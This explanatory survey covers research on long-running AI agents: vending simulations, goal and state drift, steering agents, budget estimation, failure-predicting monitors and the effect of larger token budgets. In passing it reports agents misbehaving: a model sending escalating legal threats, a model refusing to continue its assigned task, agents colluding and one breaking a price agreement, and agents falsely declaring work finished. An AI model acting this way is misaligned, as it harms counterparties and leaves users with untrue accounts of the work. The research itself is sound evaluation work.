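- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

Whenever an agent replied without using a tool, the scaffold sent an automatic message telling it to continue its mission. This kept the loop running, but Claude answered that the business no longer existed and was still refusing to continue hundreds of messages later. Such a message helps an agent that is only waiting for instructions much more than one that has decided the task is over.

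Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early in one run, but hundreds of messages later it reread a delivery email and found that the email had arrived after its attempt to restock. It then restocked the machine and made some sales. Correcting its mistake about the timing helped when the scaffold's repeated instruction to continue had not.

### Breakdowns and the full context window

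Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the agents broke down when their 30,000 tokens of visible history filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history was full after 51 days on average, but its sales stopped only after 102 days. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling after 8 days, before its history filled up on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between when the history filled up and when sales stopped was only 0.167.

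That correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days and filled its history after 111. Excluding that model raises the correlation among the other eight to about 0.81. But even a high correlation would not show that a full history causes breakdowns, because an agent that does little each day takes more days to reach either point.

The individual dates are better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history had stopped growing, so a growing context can't explain why it eventually stopped. But old messages continued to drop out, and the agent may have lost facts it needed. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of visible history than with 10,000, which suggests that seeing more of the past didn't help. This is uncertain because each setting had five runs and the results varied widely.

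Later models have attempted harder versions of the task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor that lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on another variant, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

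This amount can't be compared with the 2025 results because the competition and the length of the runs differ. It suggests that current agents can keep such a business going for much longer, although an average can hide individual breakdowns. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. This broke an agreement but was consistent with the goal of making money, so it isn't goal drift.

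### Losing the goal and losing the facts

The vending agents that misjudged a delivery were at first still trying to run the business, but they were acting on mistaken beliefs about what had happened. Some of them later pursued something else, such as a criminal complaint. Two papers from 2026 try to separate failures caused by mistaken beliefs from failures caused by losing sight of the goal.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes commitment drift from binding drift. In commitment drift, the intention disappears from the agent's later contexts. In binding drift, the intention and the object it concerns are both present, but the agent no longer connects them correctly. An agent that intends to press the red switch might forget the plan, or remember it and press the blue switch.

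Arjmandi's agent plays puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3. Ordinary code stores the agent's plan and tracks which object each goal concerns, and each of these aids can be turned off. The abandonment score is the share of scored steps at which the agent neither takes the planned action nor hits the planned target. The binding score measures how often it takes the planned action on the wrong object.

| Aids in use | Binding score | Abandonment score |
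|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stored plan only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Links between goals and objects only | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Neither | Undefined | Undefined |

The jump from 0 to 1 follows largely from how the experiment works. With the stored plan switched off, the program still computes the plan that the full system would have followed, hides it from the agent, and counts every departure from it as abandonment. Because the agent never sees this plan, the score is evidence that it acts differently without the plan, but not that it held an intention and lost it.

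The program checks where each action lands, whether or not the agent receives the links, so the binding score stays at zero and the experiment never produces binding drift. The main comparison also covers only one game, with three runs per setting, and only two of the three runs without a stored plan produced an abandonment score. No agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs. The distinction between binding drift and abandonment is useful, but these results are weak evidence that the two occur separately in ordinary agents.

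*State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) deals with the loss of facts. It defines state drift as a lasting mismatch between the real state of the environment and the agent's written description of it. At each step, D is the share of facts that are missing from the description or wrong, and the total over a run of T steps is

Δ(T) = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(T).

If an agent has one of four facts wrong for eight steps, D is 0.25 at each step and the total is 2. This definition is broader than the one in the first section, which requires the current facts to be in the agent's context.

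The experiments used Gemma-2B, a very small model, on two simple tasks. Errors appeared early and persisted, and a larger context made no difference. The preprint concludes that state drift is a structural limitation of agents that describe the world in ordinary language.

The evidence doesn't support such a general conclusion. Some facts changed without the agent seeing the change, and more context can't supply information the agent never received. All the runs with lasting drift failed, but there were no successful runs to compare them with. The preprint's claim that the agent's reasoning remained coherent is also based on the steady length of that reasoning, which is weak evidence of its quality.

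The vending runs are better evidence that a false belief can ruin a run, because the same models sometimes succeeded at the same task. But a false belief and a changed goal can occur in the same run, one after the other. Claude first believed that the goods had arrived, then that the business had failed, and only then refused to continue. The last messages alone would suggest that Claude had lost sight of the goal, although its first error was about a delivery.

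### Does steering an agent back restore performance?

If an agent pursues a temporary subgoal instead of the user's goal, a second model could notice and intervene. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* tests this with agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In one example, the agent's first search identified the actress it needed, but it ran three more searches about the same film instead of moving on to the next part of the question.

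The steering agent, based on Qwen3-8B, reads the question and the search agent's history after each step. It works in two stages:

1. It makes a quick yes-or-no judgment about whether the next action is likely to affect the final result. This takes about 0.3 seconds.
2. If the answer is yes, it reasons at length and writes a short note, which takes about 30 seconds. The search agent sees the note for its next action only.

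In training, the steering agent writes four different notes at the same point in a run. The search agent continues from each one, and also without a note, and the differences in the final results show which notes helped. They also show where intervention matters. The priority of a point in the run is

q = average of |R(j) − b| over the four notes,

where R(j) is the average result after note j and b is the average result without a note. Suppose the result without a note is 0.4 and the four notes lead to 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The differences are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.2, so q is 0.15.

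Steering improved all four search agents. The scores below measure how closely the words of the answers match the correct ones, averaged over seven sets of questions:

| Search agent | Without steering | With trained steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 39.6 |
| Phi-4 | 35.4 | 41.3 |

Qwen received about one note per question and needed slightly fewer turns than before, so the gain didn't come from a longer search. Before training, the steering agent raised Qwen's score by only 1.8 points. In a team of five agents, the untrained steering agent lowered the score (by 7.1 points when it reviewed every handoff), while the trained one raised it by up to 5.3 points.

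These gains may come partly from better search advice, so they don't show that restoring the goal restored performance. The question was in the search agent's context throughout, and the notes did more than repeat it, since the steering agent is instructed to name the exact search to run, the evidence to reread or the correction to make. The steering agent also uses a stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B, so some of the improvement may be search skill that the weaker model lacked. Qwen's gain rose to 17.1 points at the highest rate of intervention, which is equally consistent with added search skill and with corrected drift.

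The training doesn't target goal drift specifically either, because q is high wherever a note changes the result, including when an agent is pursuing the right goal with a poor search term. The extra searches about the film could equally be a wrong branch that looked plausible, like many of the off-path tool calls in *PlanBench-XL*.

A cleaner test would compare these notes with ones that only restate the question. If restating the question worked as well, losing sight of the goal would be the likely cause. The other experiments suggest that a reminder would help some agents more than others. When Arike and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state its goal, in one case it noted that it still held high-emission stocks and recommended selling two of them. But several newer models that took over a portfolio that had already drifted could already state their goal and still didn't sell.

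## Can an agent tell that it is on a dead end or short of budget?

Agents usually recognize a failing run late, if at all. In runs that later failed, most models still predicted success when researchers asked them after 60 percent of the budget was gone. Small separate monitors can catch some failures earlier with little compute, but they also stop runs that would have succeeded. Showing agents their remaining budget slightly improves web search, but on larger jobs some agents that could see their budget still used it all and delivered nothing.

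### The judgment an agent needs

At each step, an agent has to judge how much work remains, how likely its current approach is to succeed, and how much budget is left. The scaffold can supply the exact remaining budget, but the agent has to estimate the other two from an unfinished run.

Suppose an agent has 20 steps left and its estimate of the remaining work is off by 10 steps:

| Steps really needed | Agent's estimate | What the agent does | Result |
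|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Declares the task finished | Stops too soon |
| 28 | 18 | Continues | Reaches the cap with 8 steps of work left |
| 12 | 22 | Gives up | Stops with enough budget to finish |

The first two rows both show an underestimate of 10 steps, so optimism can make an agent stop too soon on one task and persist too long on another. When the robot agents in WorldLeague mistakenly declare success, their error resembles the one in the first row.

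The agent also has to compare its current approach with the alternatives. Suppose 20 more steps on the current branch have a 10 percent chance of success, and the same 20 steps on a fresh attempt have a 40 percent chance. If the agent estimates the branch's chance at 60 percent, it will stay, and its chance of success will be 30 percentage points lower than if it had started over. If the branch's true chance is 60 percent and the agent estimates 10, it will start over and lower its chance of success by 20 points.

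An agent's forecast of its own token use is of limited value before a task begins, when the agent has less information than it will partway through. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents' predictions before starting a task correlated only weakly to moderately with their actual token use.

### Asking the agent during the run

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, could make this judgment mid-run. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, search questions, software repair and the management of a simulated warehouse. The test has three steps:

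1. The model attempts the task while the researchers record the cost of each turn and the outcome.
2. They replay the record up to a given turn and tell the model how much it has used and what the total budget is.
3. The model gives a lower and an upper bound on the tokens it still needs, or answers "impossible".

The researchers ask the model for estimates during a replay because making them during the original run would add to its token use. In the warehouse task, the model estimates money, time and storage space instead of tokens.

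For runs that succeeded, an interval from L to H scores

S = 1 − (H − L) / R, if R lies between L and H,

where R is the amount the run really went on to use. The score is zero if the interval misses R, if it is wider than R, or if the model answered "impossible". Suppose the run used another 1,000 tokens. An interval of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7, while 500 to 900 scores zero. A separate score measures how well the model recognizes runs that will fail.

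On failed runs, models that had used 60 percent of their budget still predicted more than 70 percent of the time that they could finish. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it.

Models that were good at a task did not necessarily estimate its cost well. On software repair, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 72 percent of the tasks, but only 30 percent of its intervals contained the true cost. GPT-5.2 Instant solved fewer tasks, 58 percent, but 44 percent of its intervals contained the true cost.

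To measure the waste, Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended at the model's first "impossible":

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" answers during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
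| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |

The rule would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

These savings look surprisingly large for models that recognize failure so late. One reason may be that a single answer of "impossible" ends the run, and a long run includes many checks where the model could give that answer. If a model had an independent 10 percent chance of giving it at each check, ten checks would stop a failing run 65 percent of the time.

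The savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and near zero on search questions, where most runs were short. The warehouse failures are partly artificial because that task has no natural pass mark. The researchers set cash targets and budgets afterward that made half the runs count as failures, which added 64 failures to each model's total.

"Impossible" here also means only that the agent can't finish within the cap. If a puzzle needs 3,000 tokens and the cap is 2,500, "impossible" is the right answer even when the agent's approach is sound. So the answer doesn't show whether the agent needs a new approach or just more budget.

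### What training changed

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to make these estimates for Sokoban. Fine-tuning on correct answers raised its accuracy at telling feasible cases from impossible ones from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. Half the test cases were feasible, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. The low starting score suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form before fine-tuning, and the researchers conclude that it already had much of the ability.

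Predicting the cost was harder. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 47 percent of the model's predicted intervals contained the true cost, up from 10.5 percent. The reinforcement learning rewarded narrow, correct intervals. The midpoint of the trained model's interval was typically off by 28 percent. With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time or to produce invalid answers.

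The training also transferred poorly. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17 to 36 percent of the reward they earned on the first. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on software repair itself, only 53 percent of its answers had a valid format, and it produced no usable intervals.

### A separate monitor that predicts failure

Another option is to give the judgment to a second model. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to predict whether a coding agent's run will eventually fail its tests. Unlike "impossible" in *BAGEN*, the prediction doesn't depend on a budget, so a run that passes counts as a success however many resources it uses.

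The monitor was trained on 61,315 excerpts from finished runs by GPT models, each covering up to three consecutive actions and their results. Every excerpt from a failed run was labeled "abort", even if the agent was still doing well at that point, so the monitor learned which runs tend to fail, not which ones can no longer succeed.

The monitor checks a run at step 5 and every three steps after that. It reads the step number and the three latest actions with their results, and produces a probability for "abort". The scaffold stops the run if the average probability from five separately trained copies of the monitor reaches a threshold. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that it would have stopped at most 5 percent of a sample of successful runs.

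They then tested the monitor on two sets of software repairs and two agents. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Tasks and agent | Successful runs lost | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% |
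| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro, the monitor stopped more successful runs than failing ones, yet the cost per solved task fell by almost a quarter. The following formula shows how that can happen:

new cost per solved task / old cost per solved task = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

Here g is the share of the agent's costs that stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the agent's original costs, and r is the share of successes lost. Monitoring lowers the cost per solved task only if g is greater than m + r. For Luna on Pro, r is 0.278 and the cost per solved task fell to 0.758 of the original. A user would therefore pay about 45 percent less in total but get 28 percent fewer repairs, which is a poor trade for anyone who needs the 40 repairs that were lost.

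The threshold was meant to stop 5 percent of successful runs but stopped 28 percent. Luna's successful runs were longer on Pro, with a median of 16 steps compared with 13 on Verified, and every extra check is another chance to cross the threshold. Liang and colleagues also suggest that the scores may have shifted on the new tasks.

The monitor's predictions are only modestly better than chance. Given one excerpt from a failing run and one from a successful run at a similar point in spending, it scores the failing one higher about 62 percent of the time for Luna on Verified. The figure is lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 56 percent, probably because the training data came only from GPT models.

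Large models can predict better and still cost more than they save. Claude Opus 5 ranked 75 percent of such pairs correctly when it judged Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on Verified. Its decisions avoided 16 percent of the agent's costs, but reading the runs added 45 percent and its decisions lost 4 percent of the successes, so the cost per solved task rose by 35 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks on Luna's 425 Verified runs cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent on the runs. The small monitor's checks cost $0.44.

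### Reading internal states and token probabilities

*StopLoss* uses only text, so it works with models whose internal computations can't be inspected. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an action. After each of the first six turns, the probes predict whether the run will fail.

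A successful run has to pass all six checks. If two checks each reject 2 percent of successful runs, and they reject different runs, together they reject 4 percent. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose the thresholds jointly to keep a target share of successful runs. They also calculated that a developer needs at least 299 successful runs that were not used to set up the monitor to certify with 95 percent confidence that it keeps 99 percent of successes.

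When set to keep 90 percent of successful runs, the monitors saved 25 to 60 percent of the generated tokens, depending on the model and task. The tasks were a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop, and the models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The monitors sometimes saved far more than one that used outward signs (error messages, output length and token probabilities). With a 95 percent target, probes on Qwen3-1.7B saved 42 percent of the tokens in the shop, compared with 10 percent for the monitor that used outward signs.

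Some probes were already good at predicting failure after the agent's first action. An agent has had little opportunity to take a wrong branch by then, so these probes may be detecting tasks that are too hard for the model rather than runs that have gone wrong.

Token probabilities are easier to obtain than internal states. They are the probabilities the model assigned to each token it wrote, and low values suggest uncertainty. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) combined the ten lowest probabilities at each step with the length of the output and its overlap with the previous step. For agents based on 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models running on a laptop, stopping runs early based on these signals reduced the energy wasted on failures by 15 to 20 percent and lost fewer than 5 percent of the successes.

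The same method did no better than chance on Qwen3-1.7B, where the probes had worked well. Pham and colleagues suggest that the larger model expresses its confidence more clearly. The tasks differed, but the two results together suggest that a small model's internal state can contain a warning that its token probabilities don't show.

The savings from these monitors aren't directly comparable because one is measured in money per solved task, another in tokens and the third in energy. The monitors also lost different shares of successful runs.

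Stopping a run saves resources but doesn't solve the task. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a small monitor to stop coding runs, then restarted them. When the new attempt could use the earlier edits, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 66.6 to 71.8 percent. When it started from scratch, the share was 66.8 percent. Wang and colleagues set the monitor to allow false alarms on about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, so preserving the work may matter more than avoiding every mistaken stop.

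### Is showing the budget enough?

The scaffold can show an agent exactly how much of its budget is left. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed every tool result with a short message listing the calls used and remaining. The agents answered hard questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a budget of 100 calls for each tool.

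Without the message, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 14 searches and opened one or two pages per question on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. It often stopped because it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. With the message, its accuracy rose from 12.6 to 14.6 percent. Across three models and three tests, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The agents also received advice on how to search at different budget levels, which may explain part of the gains.

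Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, set a harder budgeting problem. Each agent had to process millions of items, for example by extracting one attribute from each product listing. Querying a large model for every item would have used far more than the budget of 5 million tokens, so the agent had to build something that used less of the budget, such as a small model or a program. Output tokens counted double, and cached input tokens counted one-tenth.

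The agents had tools that reported the remaining tokens and time. The prompt included instructions to use these tools regularly and a warning that the scaffold would stop the run when either budget ran out. Even so, 21 of the 60 runs hit the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. Four of the eight were GPT-5.6 Sol runs.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one by one. The budget ran out soon afterward. A count of the remaining tokens doesn't show how many the next action will use, and a single command can start thousands of requests that each use tokens. The agent could have estimated the script's token use by testing a few items first. When Sonthalia and colleagues ran a comparison on the same task, GLM 5.3 Flash used the full 5 million tokens to label 12,765 items, or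 about 390 tokens each.

They also repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the limit. Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance. But after the repeats, 47 of the 60 runs still scored clearly below the same model answering items one at a time, down from 48. Poor budgeting therefore explains some of the weak results, but not most of them.

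Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake. It opened the input file and received only the first 49 lines, with a warning that the output was incomplete. It treated these 49 items as the full set, answered them, and declared the task finished with about 4.95 million tokens left. Information about its budget could not correct its error about the amount of work.

### Letting the scaffold decide

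*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that uses the remaining budget to choose which line of inquiry, or branch, the agent pursues. The method, called budget-aware value tree search, keeps several branches open. After each step, the agent's own model scores how much the step added. If the step added nothing, the scaffold prompts the agent to try a different approach. If the step helped, the agent continues along that branch or, once the score is high enough, writes an answer.

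The scaffold picks the next branch at random, with probabilities proportional to

w = V^(1/r),

where V is the branch's value and r is the share of the budget left, using whichever of tool calls or tokens is scarcer. Suppose two branches have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget, the scaffold picks the better one 67 percent of the time. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4 and the figure rises to 94 percent. The search thus starts broadly and narrows as the budget runs down.

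Li and colleagues compared this with running independent attempts and taking the most common answer. On four sets of questions that require several searches, GPT-OSS-20B answered 33.8 percent correctly with tree search and at most 5 tool calls, about the same as the 33.4 percent it reached with independent attempts and 20 calls.

With up to 10 calls, they also added the parts of the method one at a time:

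| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 26.8% |
| Tree with randomly chosen branches | 21.5% |
| Tree with the critic's scores | 30.9% |
| Tree with the critic's scores and the budget rule | 38.8% |

Keeping several branches open made results worse until the scaffold had a way to choose between them. The budget rule then added another 7.9 percentage points. If the budget is nearly gone and there is no answer yet, the scaffold makes the model write one from the most promising branch. A similar rule might have helped the agents that never delivered their files.

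The budgets in this comparison count tool calls and output tokens but not the input the model rereads on each branch, so the savings in money may be smaller. Li and colleagues prove that the search will reach an answer given enough budget, but they assume that a path with steady progress exists and don't show that the answer will be right. Switching branches is also easier in question answering than in many other tasks. A search agent can return to an earlier branch by rereading its text, whereas a coding agent would also have to restore the files it had changed.

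## What does a larger budget buy?

A run that was still making progress when it reached the limit can succeed with a larger budget. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), budgets far above the usual ones raised scores by about 12 percentage points on advanced mathematics and on expert questions, but by less than 1 point on software repair and medical conversations. On most of the benchmarks, agents that never found a correct answer usually ended up repeating a wrong one with budget left. Newer models tend to gain more from long runs than older ones, so a low limit understates their ability more.

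### The AISI experiment

McFadyen and colleagues measured how scores change with the budget, using 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model was tested on every benchmark. The main experiment covers five benchmarks and six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. For the two cybersecurity benchmarks, they reused earlier AISI runs.

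| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking exercises | 71 | 50 million |
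| The Last Ones | Attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

Compaction let the runs continue past the context window. The scaffold also let the agent submit up to 999 answers, whereas in most published tests the first submission ends the run. After each answer, the scaffold prompted the agent to refine it or try a substantially different approach.

In the main experiment, each model attempted each task five times without feedback and five times with it. Without feedback, the agent learned only that the scaffold had saved its answer. With feedback, it also learned whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and a fully correct answer ended the run.

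The score at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = runs with a correct submission within t tokens / all runs.

HealthBench uses the best score so far instead. Either way, the curve can't fall, even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. A user without an answer key would receive the last answer, even if an earlier one was better. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission, results dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept a correct repair once they had it.

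### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues took the usual budgets from published evaluations and used their own runs to convert limits in turns or minutes into tokens. Where published limits varied, they measured the gain from the highest one. The last column below divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare:

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
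|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two software benchmarks have similar entries in the fourth column but different ones in the fifth. On Terminal-Bench, the budget grew by only 37 percent, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget nearly doubled, but the score barely changed.

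The gain from a larger budget depends just as much on the starting budget. Published time limits on Terminal-Bench correspond to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post about the same research, reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens. A limit of 7 million would already capture most of that gain, so raising it to 10 million would add little.

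The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. It is based on 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks. The gains also varied between models by nearly as much as the average gain, both on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam.

McFadyen and colleagues took the scores for small budgets from the same long runs, by checking what each agent had achieved after using that many tokens. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents, notes that this matches a separate run with a small budget only if the agent's behavior doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might submit sooner and score better than the first million tokens of a longer run suggest. METR recommends telling agents their budget, but considers the size of this effect unclear.

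McFadyen and colleagues also compared older and newer models task by task. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. They left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. On every other benchmark, newer models had more tasks within reach, and on all but HealthBench they also solved those tasks more reliably. Newer models saved tokens less consistently, with no clear improvement on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The two oldest models stopped improving on FrontierMath earlier than the later ones, which generally kept improving at larger budgets.

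### How the unsolved runs ended

A run in the main experiment ended when the agent gave a correct answer (if it received feedback), used up its budget or repeated an answer. The last column gives the share of unsolved runs that ended in repetition. For FrontierMath, it is 30.3 / (30.3 + 5.0).

| Benchmark, with feedback | Solved | Repeated answer | Budget exhausted | Repetition among unsolved runs |
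|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 86% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 61% |

These agents had information showing that their answer was wrong but submitted an equivalent one. Most never reached the existing cap, so raising it would have made no difference under these rules. The exception is Terminal-Bench, where about 39 percent of unsolved runs used the whole budget, which fits with its curve still rising at the cap.

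However, a program called a repetition guard, not the agents, ended these runs when a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, classified at least three consecutive submissions as equivalent. Some agents might have tried something new on the next attempt, so the table doesn't show that the rest of the budget would have been useless.

The guard was also easier to avoid on some benchmarks. It normally counted only consecutive submissions, so running a command before resubmitting the same result reset the count. On FrontierMath, commands in between did not reset it. The usual rule may have let some stuck agents on Terminal-Bench continue to the cap, but SWE-Bench Pro used the same rule and almost none of its runs reached the cap.

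In runs without feedback, repetition doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed. Between 92 and 100 percent of these runs ended in repetition on four benchmarks, and 66 percent did on Terminal-Bench. McFadyen and colleagues describe 92 to 100 percent as a share of unsolved runs on three of the benchmarks, but the rows without feedback count every run, including those with a correct answer. An agent that has the right answer and is told only that the scaffold saved it has good reason to submit it again.

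### More than one submission

Allowing further submissions often helped more than raising the cap. The table shows how many points each benchmark gained between the first submission and the best result reached:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 without feedback, 5 with |
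| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 without feedback, 3 with |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 without feedback, 13 with |

On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the usual budget added 0.3 points, while letting the agent continue after its first submission added 12.7, even when it didn't know whether that submission was right. An ordinary test ends at the first submission, so the runs behind those 12.7 points would have counted as failures with budget left, and more tokens could not have helped them.

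This result is more encouraging than the one from *PlanBench-XL*, where similar prompts barely helped most models. Some tools in that test were faulty or misleading, whereas an agent repairing software has files it can reread and tests it can rerun.

Feedback clearly raised the chance of eventual success on only two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where a program can check the work, as with code or formal proofs. A person who asks an expert question usually has no answer key, so the 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence of how much feedback would help in ordinary use. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which an agent could have solved by trying each option.

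### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator can also spend a larger budget on fresh attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. In practice p is unknown, so evaluators estimate pass@k from recorded runs. If c of n runs succeeded, the standard estimate is

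pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It gives the chance that k runs, picked at random from the n, include at least one success. With two successes in ten runs and k = 5, this is 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent. The estimate is higher than 67 percent because two successes in ten runs don't establish that p is exactly 0.2.

McFadyen and colleagues used this measure to compare one run on the full budget with ten runs on a tenth of it each. They averaged the results over the six models:

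| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Tokens per short run | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 1 million | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 500,000 | About 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 1 million | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 1 million | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 3 million | 23–30 million |

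The last column shows why restarts help little with software and mathematics until the budget is large. Each new attempt has to read the project or set up the problem again, and it can't succeed if it runs out of tokens during that work. A question from Humanity's Last Exam requires no setup, so even a short attempt has a chance of succeeding.

The single long run and the ten attempts had equal token budgets, but they probably didn't use the same number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 2 to 4 percent of runs used all their tokens, so the single long run usually stopped well short of its limit. The ten attempts may have used more tokens in total, which may explain some of their 19-point advantage.

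Another problem with the HealthBench result is that GPT-4o-mini graded it and often disagreed with stronger judges. In a sample of submissions, it scored 17 percent at least 0.2 too high and 18 percent at least 0.2 too low, on a scale where 0.38 counted as a success. Pass@10 requires only one good result in ten, so a grade that is too high can turn a failure into a success, while one that is too low often changes nothing. The errors may therefore raise pass@10 even if they cancel out on average, as McFadyen and colleagues argue. The grading on Humanity's Last Exam was much better, with one wrong answer in 2,186 marked as correct.

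Newer models gained less from restarts on all five benchmarks. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on FrontierMath with one long run than with ten short ones, as did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. Evidently, these models could use a long run to keep working on a problem after a short one would have ended.

Whether restarts are worth the money depends on the price of an attempt and its chance of success. METR's review describes a measure called the cost of a pass:

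cost of a pass = cost of one attempt / chance that it succeeds.

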